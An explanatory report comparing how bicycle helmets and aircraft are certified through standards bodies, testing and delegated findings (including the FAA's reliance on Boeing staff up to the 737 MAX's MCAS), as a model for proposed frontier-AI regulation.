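# Certifying safety-critical AI through standards bodies and a delegated regulator

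## What do standard setting, certification and delegation mean?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for the United States to regulate the most capable AI models much as it regulates aviation. He used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his proposal, developers would have to put such models through technical testing and auditing, "like airplanes", and the government could block or reverse a release that fell short. In November he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), one of which was testing and auditing.

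In aviation, the law sets safety objectives, committees of engineers write much of the technical detail, and the regulator, or people acting for it, decide whether a design complies. The committees belong to standards bodies, usually private organisations that write technical standards by consensus. Certification formally allows a product into use or onto the market after somebody has found that it meets the requirements. People use "delegation" more loosely, for at least three different transfers of power or work. Bicycle helmet regulation involves all of this on a smaller scale than airliner regulation, and the US agency that regulates helmets has published its reasoning at length.

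### Five functions in one bicycle helmet

Regulating a dangerous product involves five functions: setting the acceptable risk, writing the technical specification, testing the product, deciding whether it complies, and stopping it if it fails. Different people can carry out different functions, as they do for helmets.

No helmet protects against every crash, so somebody has to choose how much protection is enough. In the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act of 1994, Congress directed the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, to write a mandatory standard, leaving much of the choice to the agency. *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) explains the CPSC's decisions. The president of a BMX association had asked for helmets that could take the harder crashes of racing and jumping, but the CPSC declined to raise the force in its test. A more protective helmet costs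 more, weighs more and is less comfortable, and if riders leave it at home, the loss in safety could outweigh the gain. Helmet use was already low, at about 18% of cyclists in 1993. Setting the acceptable risk means deciding how much injury to tolerate in exchange for other benefits, which laboratory tests alone can't settle.

The technical specification expresses the judgement in numbers. In the test described in CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, a tester straps the helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer, then drops it about 2 metres onto a flat steel anvil, or about 1.2 metres onto a rounded or kerb-shaped one. The helmet fails if the peak reading exceeds 300 g (300 times the acceleration due to gravity). The tester needs at least eight samples of each size: two at room temperature, two chilled, two heated, and two tested straight after soaking for 4 to 24 hours.

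Technical specifications contain decisions about risk, even when the people who write them have a purely technical job. The helmet rule sets a line around the shell below which testers may not strike, and this line determines which blows to the head a helmet must withstand. Technisearch, an Australian engineering firm, had examined 104 helmets from accidents and compared the lines in two standards of the Snell Memorial Foundation, a private body. The area tested under the older standard covered 51% of the impacts, and the area tested under the newer one covered 65%. At the rear of the helmet, the CPSC set its own line between those two, over the objection of manufacturers who feared that the public would not buy a helmet that looked bulbous.

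Testing only produces measurements. While working with the kerb-shaped anvil, CPSC staff found that a helmet could split from the point of impact to its edge and still pass, because the reading stayed under 300 g. The agency accepted that odd results like this may justify a retest, but the rule does not require one.

Somebody must therefore make a finding of compliance, which is a decision that the evidence shows a particular design meets a particular requirement. For helmets, the manufacturer or importer makes this finding and attaches a label that serves as the certificate. The firm must base the certificate on a "reasonable testing program" covering each production lot, using either the tests in the rule or other reasonable procedures that assure compliance. Aviation regulators would call this a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a product meets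 a legal requirement. The applicant may usually propose a different method. Trek, a bicycle company, worried that a single anomalous result would block a whole lot. The CPSC replied that one failure must trigger an investigation, which should continue until it is reasonably likely that no bad helmets remain.

The power to stop a product stays with the government. The CPSC can seek recalls, injunctions, seizures and penalties, and inspect factories and shops. It generally uses these powers after a product has reached the market. In November 2026, according to CPSC's *Cipton Recalls Bicycle Helmets Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death*, the Cipton brand recalled 16,730 youth helmets that violated the impact, stability and certification requirements, and offered buyers refunds. An aircraft design, by contrast, needs a type certificate from the regulator before airlines can fly passengers in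 it. Amodei wants AI regulation to include the power both to block a release and to reverse one.

### Three acts that share the name delegation

A legislature delegates when it empowers an agency to make a decision that the legislature could have made itself. A delegated regulator is an agency that acts under such powers and may pass some of the work on to others. For example, Congress told the CPSC to protect against helmets coming off in a crash, address the risk to children, and add other provisions as appropriate, but left the agency to set the numbers. The CPSC published two proposals, received 37 comments on one and 31 on the other, and changed its draft in response.

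An agency can also rely on a standards body's text. While the CPSC worked on its rule, helmets had to meet at least one of several existing private standards. Congress named three in the Act, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Snell and ASTM, and the CPSC added five more in 1995. Lawyers call it incorporation by reference when a regulation makes a published standard binding by citing it. Congress had cited the ASTM standard without a year, so the CPSC had to clarify that the 1993 version applied. If each new ASTM version had applied automatically, a private committee would have gained a say over the future content of the law.

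CPSC issued the final rule, but much of its content came from the same sources. The 300 g limit matched the ANSI, Snell and ASTM standards. The minimum distance between two impacts on one helmet came from recent ASTM ballots. The dimensions of the dummy heads came from a draft that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) never adopted, though the major American standards had all used it.

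The remaining act is delegating findings, which means letting outsiders make them on the regulator's behalf. In aviation, these outsiders are often the manufacturer's own employees. A helmet maker's certificate is not a delegated finding, because the maker certifies on its own account and the agency makes no finding. One commenter asked the CPSC to rely on outside findings by treating helmets with Snell certification as compliant with the federal rule. The agency refused because Congress had wanted one national standard and Snell certified to its own. The CPSC also rejected Snell's proposal that it adopt the foundation's system of clearance before sale and market surveillance, saying that other products had shown high compliance without such a system. Snell's standards had served as law for four years, but its certificates did not count as proof of compliance with the rule that followed.

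That was consistent, because the reasons for each act are different. A legislature empowers an agency because it lacks the time and expertise to settle technical questions, and the agency remains answerable to it and to the courts. These reasons don't support empowering a private committee, which isn't answerable to either in the same way. An agency adopts a committee's text because the committee's engineers know the product and the industry already uses their test methods. But an engineer who can write a good impact test may still be the wrong person to judge a helmet made by their employer.

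The case for letting outsiders make findings rests mostly on capacity, and is already familiar in AI policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, argues that auditing would avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. If that is right, it is a good reason to let outsiders examine models, but not to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. An auditor can work to a standard written by a government agency as easily as to one written by industry.

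An objection to one of these arrangements may also be weak against another. Conflict of interest, for example, is a serious concern when a manufacturer's staff certify its product, but a weak objection to Congress creating an agency. Amodei wants the government to hold the power to block models, but leaves open whether an agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects should evaluate them. The private organisations would work to "certain standards". He does not specify in his list of proposals who would write those standards, although that choice may matter as much as the choice of evaluator.

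### Prescriptive, performance-based and process standards

A prescriptive standard fixes a feature of the design. Under the helmet rule, for example, nothing inside the shell may project more than 2 mm. This is easy to check with a ruler, but a manufacturer must comply even if it has a better design.

The 300 g limit is performance-based, so a maker may meet it with any foam or shape that works. Engineers call this kind of requirement a technical performance specification, meaning a measurable statement of what a product must achieve under stated test conditions, without prescribing its design. The CPSC moved further in this direction while drafting, when it dropped a rule about how much of the head a helmet must cover and kept only the test line. Makers could then, for instance, leave a vent at the back if the helmet still passed.

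A process standard governs how an organisation works. For example, helmet makers must test samples from every production lot and keep the records for at least three years. A firm could do both and still make a poor helmet, so the helmet rule uses these requirements alongside a measured limit rather than in place of one.

These types can overlap. Barry Myers, a researcher at Duke University, suggested that the CPSC consider testing helmets for resistance to penetration, because he reasoned that only those with hard shells would pass. The test was framed as a performance requirement, but it would in effect have prescribed the shell. A study of about 3,400 injured cyclists in the Seattle area offered some support for his suggestion. Hard shells seemed to protect somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers would have needed 11 times as many people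 to make it so. The CPSC rejected the test and observed that part of Myers' case concerned friction between helmet and road, which was a reason for a friction test instead.

A performance standard is useful only to the extent that what it measures is linked to the harm. For helmets, that link is fairly strong. In the same Seattle study, helmet use was associated with a 69% lower risk of head injury and a 74% lower risk of severe brain injury. The hazard also changes slowly. According to *Documents on the CPSC Bicycle Helmet Standard*, a page on a helmet information site, the agency has modified the standard only once since 1998, through a letter interpreting the wording on projections.

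### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that a product, process or organisation meets its requirements. ISO/IEC (2020) is the second edition of the field's international vocabulary. Its new terms include "decision", "impartiality" and "independence", which matter when different people do the testing and the deciding.

The simplest form of certification is self-declaration, in which the firm that makes or imports a product also vouches for it. Adult helmets are certified this way. According to CPSC's *General Use Products*, makers and importers of regulated products for adults must certify in writing that their products comply, with no outside body involved.

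Congress has since become stricter about children's products. The CPSC requires third-party testing for regulated products meant mainly for children aged 12 or younger. *CPSIA testing requirements for bicycle helmets* reports that agency staff have confirmed that this includes toddler helmets. An independent laboratory accepted by the CPSC typically runs the tests, but the manufacturer or importer still issues the certificate, according to CPSC guidance. In third-party certification proper, the outside body also certifies the product, as Snell does for helmets that meet its own standard.

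Accreditation is official confirmation that a body is competent to test, audit or certify others. It applies to the body and not to the products it examines, so an accredited laboratory can fail every helmet it receives. Accreditation can also lapse or end. Some laboratories outside the United States, for example, came off the CPSC's list in 2026. Because accreditation confirms competence, people who call for "accredited auditors" of AI are assuming that somebody can already say what a competent audit looks like.

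### Frontier models and narrow components

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition, which they usually base on the computing power used in training, the size of the developer, or what the model can do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, combines the first two criteria. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

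A developer can calculate both figures before anyone has tested the model, which is their main practical advantage. Neither measures danger, so a threshold only determines which models must be examined, and the examination is needed to find out how dangerous they are. Anthropic would focus the examination on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could amplify the other three.

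Much of the AI in safety-critical products is instead a component with one task inside a product with a stated purpose, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image or one that marks possible tumours on a scan. The regulator certifies the whole aircraft or medical device, including the component. Engineers can describe the conditions of use, say how often the component may be wrong, and trace what happens to the pilot or patient when it is.

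Certification depends heavily on knowing what a product is for, even when the product is a helmet. The CPSC defined a bicycle helmet by how the seller markets it, which excluded helmets sold only for baseball or roller hockey. Commenters asked the agency to cover skating and other sports too, but it answered that its powers under the Act stopped at bicycles and that it lacked the data on benefits and costs to require features for anything else. Covering another use would have required new evidence and a new procedure. The developer of a frontier model, by contrast, sells it for uses that customers will think of later, and the four risks on Anthropic's list include things that no customer is supposed to do with the model.

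Amodei also distinguishes between AI itself and the fields that AI speeds up. He wants binding rules for AI models to address new and fast-moving risks. In medicine, he worries more that regulators built for a slower pace will delay good drugs. A single product can involve both, as when a manufacturer builds a frontier model into a diagnostic device. The device regulator would want to know how often the diagnosis is right, but even a perfect diagnostic record would not show whether the same model could help someone design a virus.

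## How does aviation divide the work between regulator and standards bodies?

Aviation regulators write broader rules than the CPSC, which put its 300 g limit for helmets in the regulation itself. They leave much of the measurable detail to documents that a manufacturer can, in principle, choose not to use.

### From the statute to the type certificate

Section 44701 of Title 49 of the US Code requires the FAA to promote safe flight by setting minimum standards for the design and performance of aircraft, as the FAA (2016) noted when it rewrote its rules for small aeroplanes. Congress left failure rates and test methods to the agency. The FAA relied on the same section in 2024 when it revised its rules on system failures in airliners.

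The FAA uses this power to issue airworthiness rules, which bind applicants and are published in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). Part 21 sets the procedure for getting a design approved, and lets the FAA write a "special condition" when a novel feature falls outside the existing rules. Part 23 covers aeroplanes of up to 19,000 pounds and 19 passenger seats, and Part 25 covers larger ones, including airliners.

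Advisory circulars rank below the rules, and each describes a method the FAA will accept for meeting them. The circular on system failures in airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), does not have the force of law. An applicant may propose another method, and the FAA may ask for more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not satisfy the rule. But *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), also from the FAA, requires a firm that adopts the FAA's method for software to follow it "in all applicable respects".

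Many circulars refer the applicant to an industry standard. RTCA, a private US nonprofit, publishes standards for software, electronic hardware, environmental testing and security, usually together with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. SAE International publishes guidelines for assessing the safety of whole aircraft and their systems. An applicant who uses the SAE methods correctly can expect the FAA to treat them as valid.

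The applicant has to show compliance, and FAA staff or the agency's delegates then decide whether the evidence is good enough. If it is, the FAA issues a type certificate for a new design, or an amended or supplemental one for a change to an existing design. The FAA's *A Blueprint for AIR Transformation* (2017), a plan for its certification service, places final accountability for compliance on the organisations that seek or hold approvals.

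The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar layered system. EU legislation sets essential requirements, and EASA adds detail through certification specifications and "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC). Part 25 is binding law, but EASA's specifications bind a manufacturer only once EASA includes them in the certification basis, the set of requirements for a particular project.

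| Layer | United States | European Union | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 49 U.S.C. 44701 | Basic Regulation | Legislature |
| Airworthiness requirements for airliners | 14 CFR Part 25 | CS-25 | FAA; EASA |
| Accepted method for software | Advisory Circular 20-115D | AMC 20-115D | FAA; EASA |
| Software standard | RTCA DO-178C | EUROCAE ED-12C | Joint industry committee |
| Design approval | Type certificate | Type certificate | FAA; EASA |

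### Flight-control software whose failure would be catastrophic

When a manufacturer designs an airliner in which computers move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, Section 25.1309, the general rule on equipment and systems, applies to those computers. The engineers start with the function rather than the code. They list the ways pitch control could fail and work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people on board.

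The FAA limits how often each outcome may happen according to its severity. The table also lists the software level that RTCA and EUROCAE assign to each severity class. Software with no effect on safety falls into a fifth level, E.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
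| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

A sudden dive that the pilots cannot correct is catastrophic. Section 25.1309 requires such a condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids it from resulting from a single failure. The FAA takes "extremely improbable" to mean that nobody expects the condition to occur during the working life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's circular gives one in a billion as a guideline. Meeting it provides some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. EASA uses the same limit for CS-25, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024).

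The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the number arises. Start with a target of fewer than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and share the target equally among them:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 is an assumption, not a count for any particular aircraft, so the safety target based on it is partly a convention. The target still gives engineers a common goal and a way to compare designs.

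Testing could not directly confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours, because one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many, so engineers calculate the rate instead. If each of two independent control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion. This result depends heavily on the channels being independent. If the applicant cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

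Hidden failures also make the calculation less reliable, because a backup may already have failed without anyone noticing. The FAA expects designers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical and to limit how long the others can last. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

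This arithmetic does not work for software. Engineers can estimate how often a pump wears out, but a program fails because somebody made a mistake in its requirements, design or code, and two computers running the same program can make the same mistake at the same time. The FAA acknowledges that testing every possible state of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, so it accepts "development assurance" instead. This is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The work must be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are worse, so the elevator software belongs at Level A.

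DO-178C, the RTCA software standard, covers planning, development, verification, configuration management (keeping track of versions), quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. For each process, it gives objectives, activities that can achieve them, and the evidence that would show they have been met. The Art of Service's *DO-178C / ED-12C*, a page from a compliance vendor, counts 71 items in ten groups. An applicant who uses the standard must satisfy every objective assigned to the software's level.

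Level A has a stricter testing objective than Level B. Suppose the elevator software should push the nose down only if the aircraft is slow and the nose is high. At Level B, the tests must include a case where the software decides to push the nose down and one where it decides not to. At Level A, they must also show that changing only the speed can change the decision, and that changing only the nose angle can too. Some Level A objectives also require someone other than the author to check the work.

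Meeting all of these requirements does not establish a failure rate for the software. The target of one in a billion applies to the loss of pitch control, and the applicant supports it with calculations for the hardware and a record of disciplined work for the software. DO-178C is therefore largely a process standard, like the record-keeping duties for helmet makers, rather than a measured limit like the 300 g test. Nobody can verify beforehand that Level A work produces software good enough for the target, so regulators rely on engineering judgement to accept that it does.

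The applicant sends the FAA a plan and other specified records, and makes the rest available on request. If the FAA chooses not to take part in the liaison process that DO-178C describes, the applicant can treat the liaison objectives as satisfied once it has produced the required records. The standard needs a reviewer with enough expertise to spot weak evidence, but the circular doesn't specify how closely the FAA will review that evidence.

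RTCA's committee decided which tests and records Level A software needs, which is partly a decision about risk. The FAA kept control of the severity classes and probability targets. It also reserved the right to set the relationship between severity and software level, and its version would override the one in DO-178C.

The FAA does not require a probability calculation for every hazard. It exempts certain failures of emergency lighting and evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much for it to define scenarios for the calculation. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to quantify pilot error. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists review whether a crew would notice a warning and react in time, and may use a simulator. The circular's definition of an external event excludes sabotage, and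 RTCA covers deliberate attacks on aircraft electronics in separate security standards.

### Approving equipment before it has an aircraft

Suppliers often sell the same unit to several aircraft manufacturers. For such products, the FAA issues Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), each of which sets a minimum performance standard for one type of equipment. A TSO can be short because it cites an RTCA document for most of its technical content. For example, TSO-C166b covers equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position, and it cites RTCA's DO-260B for the required performance and the tests that demonstrate it. If a supplier meets the TSO, the FAA authorises it to make the unit and mark it as compliant.

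An RTCA standard is more binding when an FAA Technical Standard Order (TSO) cites it than when an advisory circular does. A supplier that wants TSO authorisation must meet the cited standard or persuade the FAA to approve a deviation. For the software inside the unit, the supplier can use DO-178C or propose an alternative. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows the same choice for European TSOs, provided that EASA approves the alternative and it ensures equivalent software safety.

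A TSO authorisation does not cover installation. Section 25.1309 applies to equipment as installed, so the aircraft manufacturer must show that the unit works properly in the aircraft and does not interfere with other systems. Conditions on board must also be no harsher than those in which the supplier tested the unit. RTCA's DO-160 supplies standard tests for conditions such as vibration. A unit can pass all these tests and still be unsuitable for a particular aircraft, because the supplier tested it without knowing everything the manufacturer would connect to it.

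### How the Part 23 rewrite moved the detail to ASTM

In the software example, the FAA recognised a standard that fitted beneath detailed regulations. It went further with small aeroplanes. *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how this came about. Two FAA-sponsored studies, in 2009 and 2013, raised concerns that Part 23, the regulations for small aeroplanes, reflected outdated technology and made it slow and difficult to certify improvements. In the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, Congress told the agency to streamline approvals. The FAA published the new Part 23 in December 2016, and it took effect in August 2017.

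The new rule mostly specifies required results rather than designs. The FAA condensed 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, which requires markings to be conspicuous and clearly indicate their function. To protect occupants in a crash, an applicant can propose any combination of belts, harnesses or other equipment that achieves the required result.

Someone still has to specify details such as how bright, how strong or how far apart things must be. Applicants have three main options. They can use standards from ASTM International, whose earlier helmet standard Congress cited in 1994. They can use much of the old, prescriptive Part 23. Or they can write their own means of compliance and ask the FAA to accept it. According to an FAA presentation in *F44 General Aviation Aircraft Regulatory Briefings* (Genster, 2021), applicants can't use the old text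 for loss of control, flight into known icing or new technology.

ASTM set up a committee called F44 to write the new standards. The FAA reviews each one and can change it before accepting it. In the first round, announced in the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), the agency accepted 63 means of compliance drawn from 30 ASTM standards. It accepted 46 as ASTM had published them and changed the other 17, more than a quarter of the total, so its review was clearly more than a formality. In the second round, announced in the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020), it reviewed 35 standards against 65 sections of Part 23.

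The standards suit familiar aircraft best. The FAA's current list, which cites a notice of 18 November 2026, is intended for traditional Part 23 aeroplanes, and novel designs need separate evaluation and possibly modified methods. The reform was meant to encourage innovation, but a firm with a new idea still has to negotiate with the regulator because committees can more easily write standards for what their members already know how to build.

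### Speed, cost and safety since 2017

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Overhauls General Aviation Airworthiness Standards* (2016), the FAA promised that the rule would shorten the time needed to bring safety-enhancing technologies to market. GAO found that by July 2020 the FAA had completed 11 supplemental type certificates under the new rule but no type certificate for a new design. Eleven applications for new designs were in progress.

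Much of the delay came from the FAA's own workload. The FAA accepted the first ASTM standards in May 2018 but did not accept or reject any more until September 2020. ASTM issued four updates in the meantime. In April 2019, the agency moved the person coordinating the reviews to other work. One applicant waited two years for full approval of its own means of compliance. Industry representatives and FAA staff told GAO that certification could take longer than under the old rules.

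The broad wording also created paperwork. One section of Part 23 might correspond to several ASTM standards, or to scattered paragraphs within them, and no official table connected the two, so applicants drew up their own. Staff at one FAA office said an applicant had produced ten times as much documentation as the previous rules would have required. Some FAA engineers and companies went back to the old Part 23 to check that a proposed method had not missed anything important. The FAA still needed as much expertise as it had before handing over the drafting, and for a time its experts had more documents to review.

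EASA completed its first projects somewhat sooner than the FAA. It issued its own performance-based version of the small-aeroplane rules, CS-23 Amendment 5, in March 2017. In the briefings compiled by Genster, Boudewijn Deuss of EASA reported that the agency had certified two new designs, the Elixir and the Bristell B23, by October 2020. At the same meeting where Deuss spoke, in June 2021, the FAA reported 13 type certificate projects in progress and none yet complete. Two aircraft are too few to show that one agency's process was better, and the applicants may have been at different stages or attempting different things.

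The FAA has since dealt with many of the problems. In March 2022 it accepted a new edition of ASTM's top-level standard, F3264, with a table connecting each regulation to the relevant sections. In June 2022 it published a guide for staff, almost five years after the rule took effect. It had delayed the effective date to prepare guidance. By April 2026 GAO had closed all seven of its recommendations as implemented.

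GAO's follow-up gives some evidence of progress. In March 2025 the FAA showed GAO an analysis in which approval times under the new rule had fallen. But approvals under the new rule started out slow and may still take longer than under the old Part 23, and GAO gives no figures for either rule. The FAA also reported that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aircraft certified under the new rule, and offered this as a measure of innovation. However, broad rules leave fewer gaps for special conditions to fill, and the same disputes may simply move to the means of compliance. EASA, by contrast, did need special conditions for the Elixir's lithium battery.

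There is little evidence on cost. An ad hoc committee on small-aeroplane certification, whose report also appears in Genster, listed cheaper safety equipment and easier entry for new firms among the reform's benefits. However, the committee's presentation did not quantify the savings, and industry had an obvious interest in the reform. One company developing a vertical-takeoff aircraft told GAO that it would have sought certification abroad first if the United States had kept the old rules.

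The reform's effect on safety is even harder to judge, because so few aircraft certified under the new rule are flying that the FAA expects to wait quite some time before it can compare their accident trends with those of earlier designs. The agency has approved electronic flight displays to replace older vacuum-driven instruments, and it cites research indicating that electronic instruments fail less often. Nine years after the reform took effect, the case for it therefore rests mainly on the reasoning behind it and on individual products.

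The FAA has nevertheless extended the approach. According to Lockwood's *FAA accepts ASTM standards for MOSAIC light-sport aircraft certification*, it accepted four ASTM standards for light-sport aircraft, which are simpler machines used mainly for recreation and training. AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* reports that the acceptance took effect on 16 July 2026, eight days before the rule it supports. The manufacturer declares that its aircraft meets the accepted standards, and the design does not need a type certificate. This is closer to the arrangement for adult bicycle helmets than to the one for airliners.

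### Who sits on the committees, and how long they take

F44 includes manufacturers, industry associations, independent experts, the FAA and other countries' regulators. Its subcommittees cover subjects such as flight, structures and systems. RTCA and EUROCAE used a joint committee for DO-178C. *What Is DO-178C?*, a page by the software supplier Wind River, says the committee divided its work among seven subgroups. Regulators take part in drafting and then decide whether to accept the result. Taking part saves time, because an FAA engineer who has followed the discussion already understands the reasons for a change. One engineer told GAO that attending meetings enabled him to agree promptly to revised standards. However, the agency therefore sometimes reviews text that its own staff helped to write.

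Regulators who sit on standards committees do not always use their right to vote. The small-aeroplane committee in Genster's briefings urged the authorities' lawyers to let specialists vote, especially against drafts, so that industry would learn early what a regulator would reject. Under ASTM's procedure, a committee must resolve negative votes before it can finish a standard. *ASTM WK87843* (2023) records a revision that members began in September 2023, mainly because of comments from certification authorities. Three items in the revision still had negative votes to resolve after a ballot the following year.

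Members' employers generally pay for their time and travel, which favours companies large enough to spare an engineer for years. ASTM and RTCA fund themselves partly through membership fees and document sales, so a firm may have to buy the standard that a public regulator recognises. The FAA pays for its own staff to attend, but GAO found that the agency had not sent everyone who should have gone to meetings of ASTM's F44 committee, because of its budget and the large number of subcommittees.

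A major revision of a standard can take many years. RTCA and EUROCAE approved the work on DO-178C in December 2004. RTCA published the result in December 2011 and EUROCAE in January 2012. The committee intended to modernise the text without making it more demanding. The FAA recognised DO-178C in July 2013 in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), and EASA followed that September with *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013). Aviation Today (2017) reported that another two years of joint work led to the aligned circulars of 2017. The FAA still lists its 2017 circular as active.

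Older versions stay in use even longer. The FAA lets an experienced developer start new projects with processes built for DO-178B, the previous edition, if those processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same level or higher. Manufacturers can reuse software approved under still earlier editions if its level and service history are acceptable. When they modify it, they must analyse what the change affects and what they need to verify again. These rules protect programs with a good record and spare firms from redoing work that may have been sound.

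Standards committees can be much quicker than a regulator, especially when they add to an existing text a piece at a time. ASTM updates the standards of its F44 committee frequently, and the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) accepted the 2024 edition of F3264, with changes, in May that year. By contrast, the FAA did not revise its circular on system failures in airliners between June 1988 and August 2024, although an advisory group had recommended changes in 2010. Even so, an applicant gains little from a new edition of a standard until the regulator has reviewed it.

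### Recognising another country's certificate

Countries recognise individual aircraft and aircraft designs differently. Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires member states to recognise the certificate of airworthiness that another member state has issued for an aircraft on its register, if the requirements for that certificate meet the convention's minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets those standards. An aircraft registered in France can therefore fly to New York without a new inspection of its design.

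Before an American airline can put a new French aircraft type on the US register, the FAA must approve the design, usually by validating EASA's type certificate. Bilateral agreements specify how much of the other authority's work each side will accept and which points it will examine itself. The FAA cooperates particularly closely with EASA and the authorities of Brazil and Canada, and aims to rely on mature partners to avoid duplicating their work.

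Shared standards make it easier for regulators to recognise each other's certificates, because two regulators that accept the same test can accept the same test report. The FAA and EASA kept the technical content of their software circulars as close as practicable for this reason. For small aeroplanes, greater flexibility in how to show compliance has sometimes made recognition harder. EASA reported in Genster's briefings that it had trouble validating certificates when the authorities had accepted different means of compliance. Two agencies with nearly identical objectives may still disagree about whether a particular test meets them. The small-aeroplane committee recommended that other authorities accept the same editions of the ASTM standards as the FAA and EASA.

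Recognition also depends on each regulator trusting the other's supervision, and a common standard does not guarantee that trust. GAO found that the FAA's oversight of manufacturers covers their certification work but not information about the aircraft's design, while EASA officials said that EASA's oversight covers every aspect of aircraft design. In a separate review of five export markets, GAO recommended that the FAA set quantifiable goals for international validation and collect data to measure whether it met them.

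## What happens when manufacturers' own staff certify compliance?

A regulator that validates a foreign type certificate relies on findings by another country's officials. In domestic certification, the FAA also relies on findings by employees of the company seeking approval.

Congress first gave the agency this power in 1958, and it now appears in Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the United States Code, *Issuance of certificates*. The head of the FAA may delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and even the issuing of the certificate, to a "qualified private person" or an employee working under that person. The FAA can set rules for its delegates, review their work, and withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. Anyone affected by a delegate's action can ask the agency to reconsider it, and the agency must change or reverse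 an action it finds unreasonable or unwarranted. The power covers findings and certificates, so the FAA still has to write the airworthiness rules itself.

The FAA delegates to individual designees, such as designated engineering representatives, who review technical data in their own specialty and may be company employees or independent consultants. It can also grant an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) to a whole company, which then picks a unit of its own staff to act for the agency under FAA-approved procedures. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, explains that Boeing employs and pays the members of its unit, although they legally represent the FAA.

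The FAA decides which requirements apply to a design and which compliance findings to delegate to the manufacturer's unit. FAA engineers make the rest of the findings and audit the unit. At the time of the 737 MAX, one FAA office did both jobs for every Boeing airliner.

### Why the FAA delegates

Delegation lets the regulator use experts it could not afford to employ. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team's report, put Boeing's ODA unit at about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it at 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some of those may have been new to the work. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme.

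Delegation is also hard to supervise with numbers like these. Twenty-four engineers were too few to replace the unit or to check much of its work.

The Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, has argued for more delegation so that the FAA can focus its limited resources on the areas most important to safety. For this to work, the agency has to identify those areas correctly, which means understanding a design before deciding who will determine whether it complies.

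Supporters can also point to aviation's safety record. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the world's airlines averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. This record shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but not how much delegation contributed, because most aviation authorities delegate and accident rates also depend on training, maintenance and air traffic control. The reviewers concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays adequately involved, and they did not ask the agency to stop delegating.

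### How MCAS changed during development

Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, a new generation of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved it in March 2017 with an amended type certificate. Under the rule for changed products, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which altered how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down without pilot command by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, described this as a change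 from a relatively benign system to "a much more aggressive system". MCAS still took its input from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

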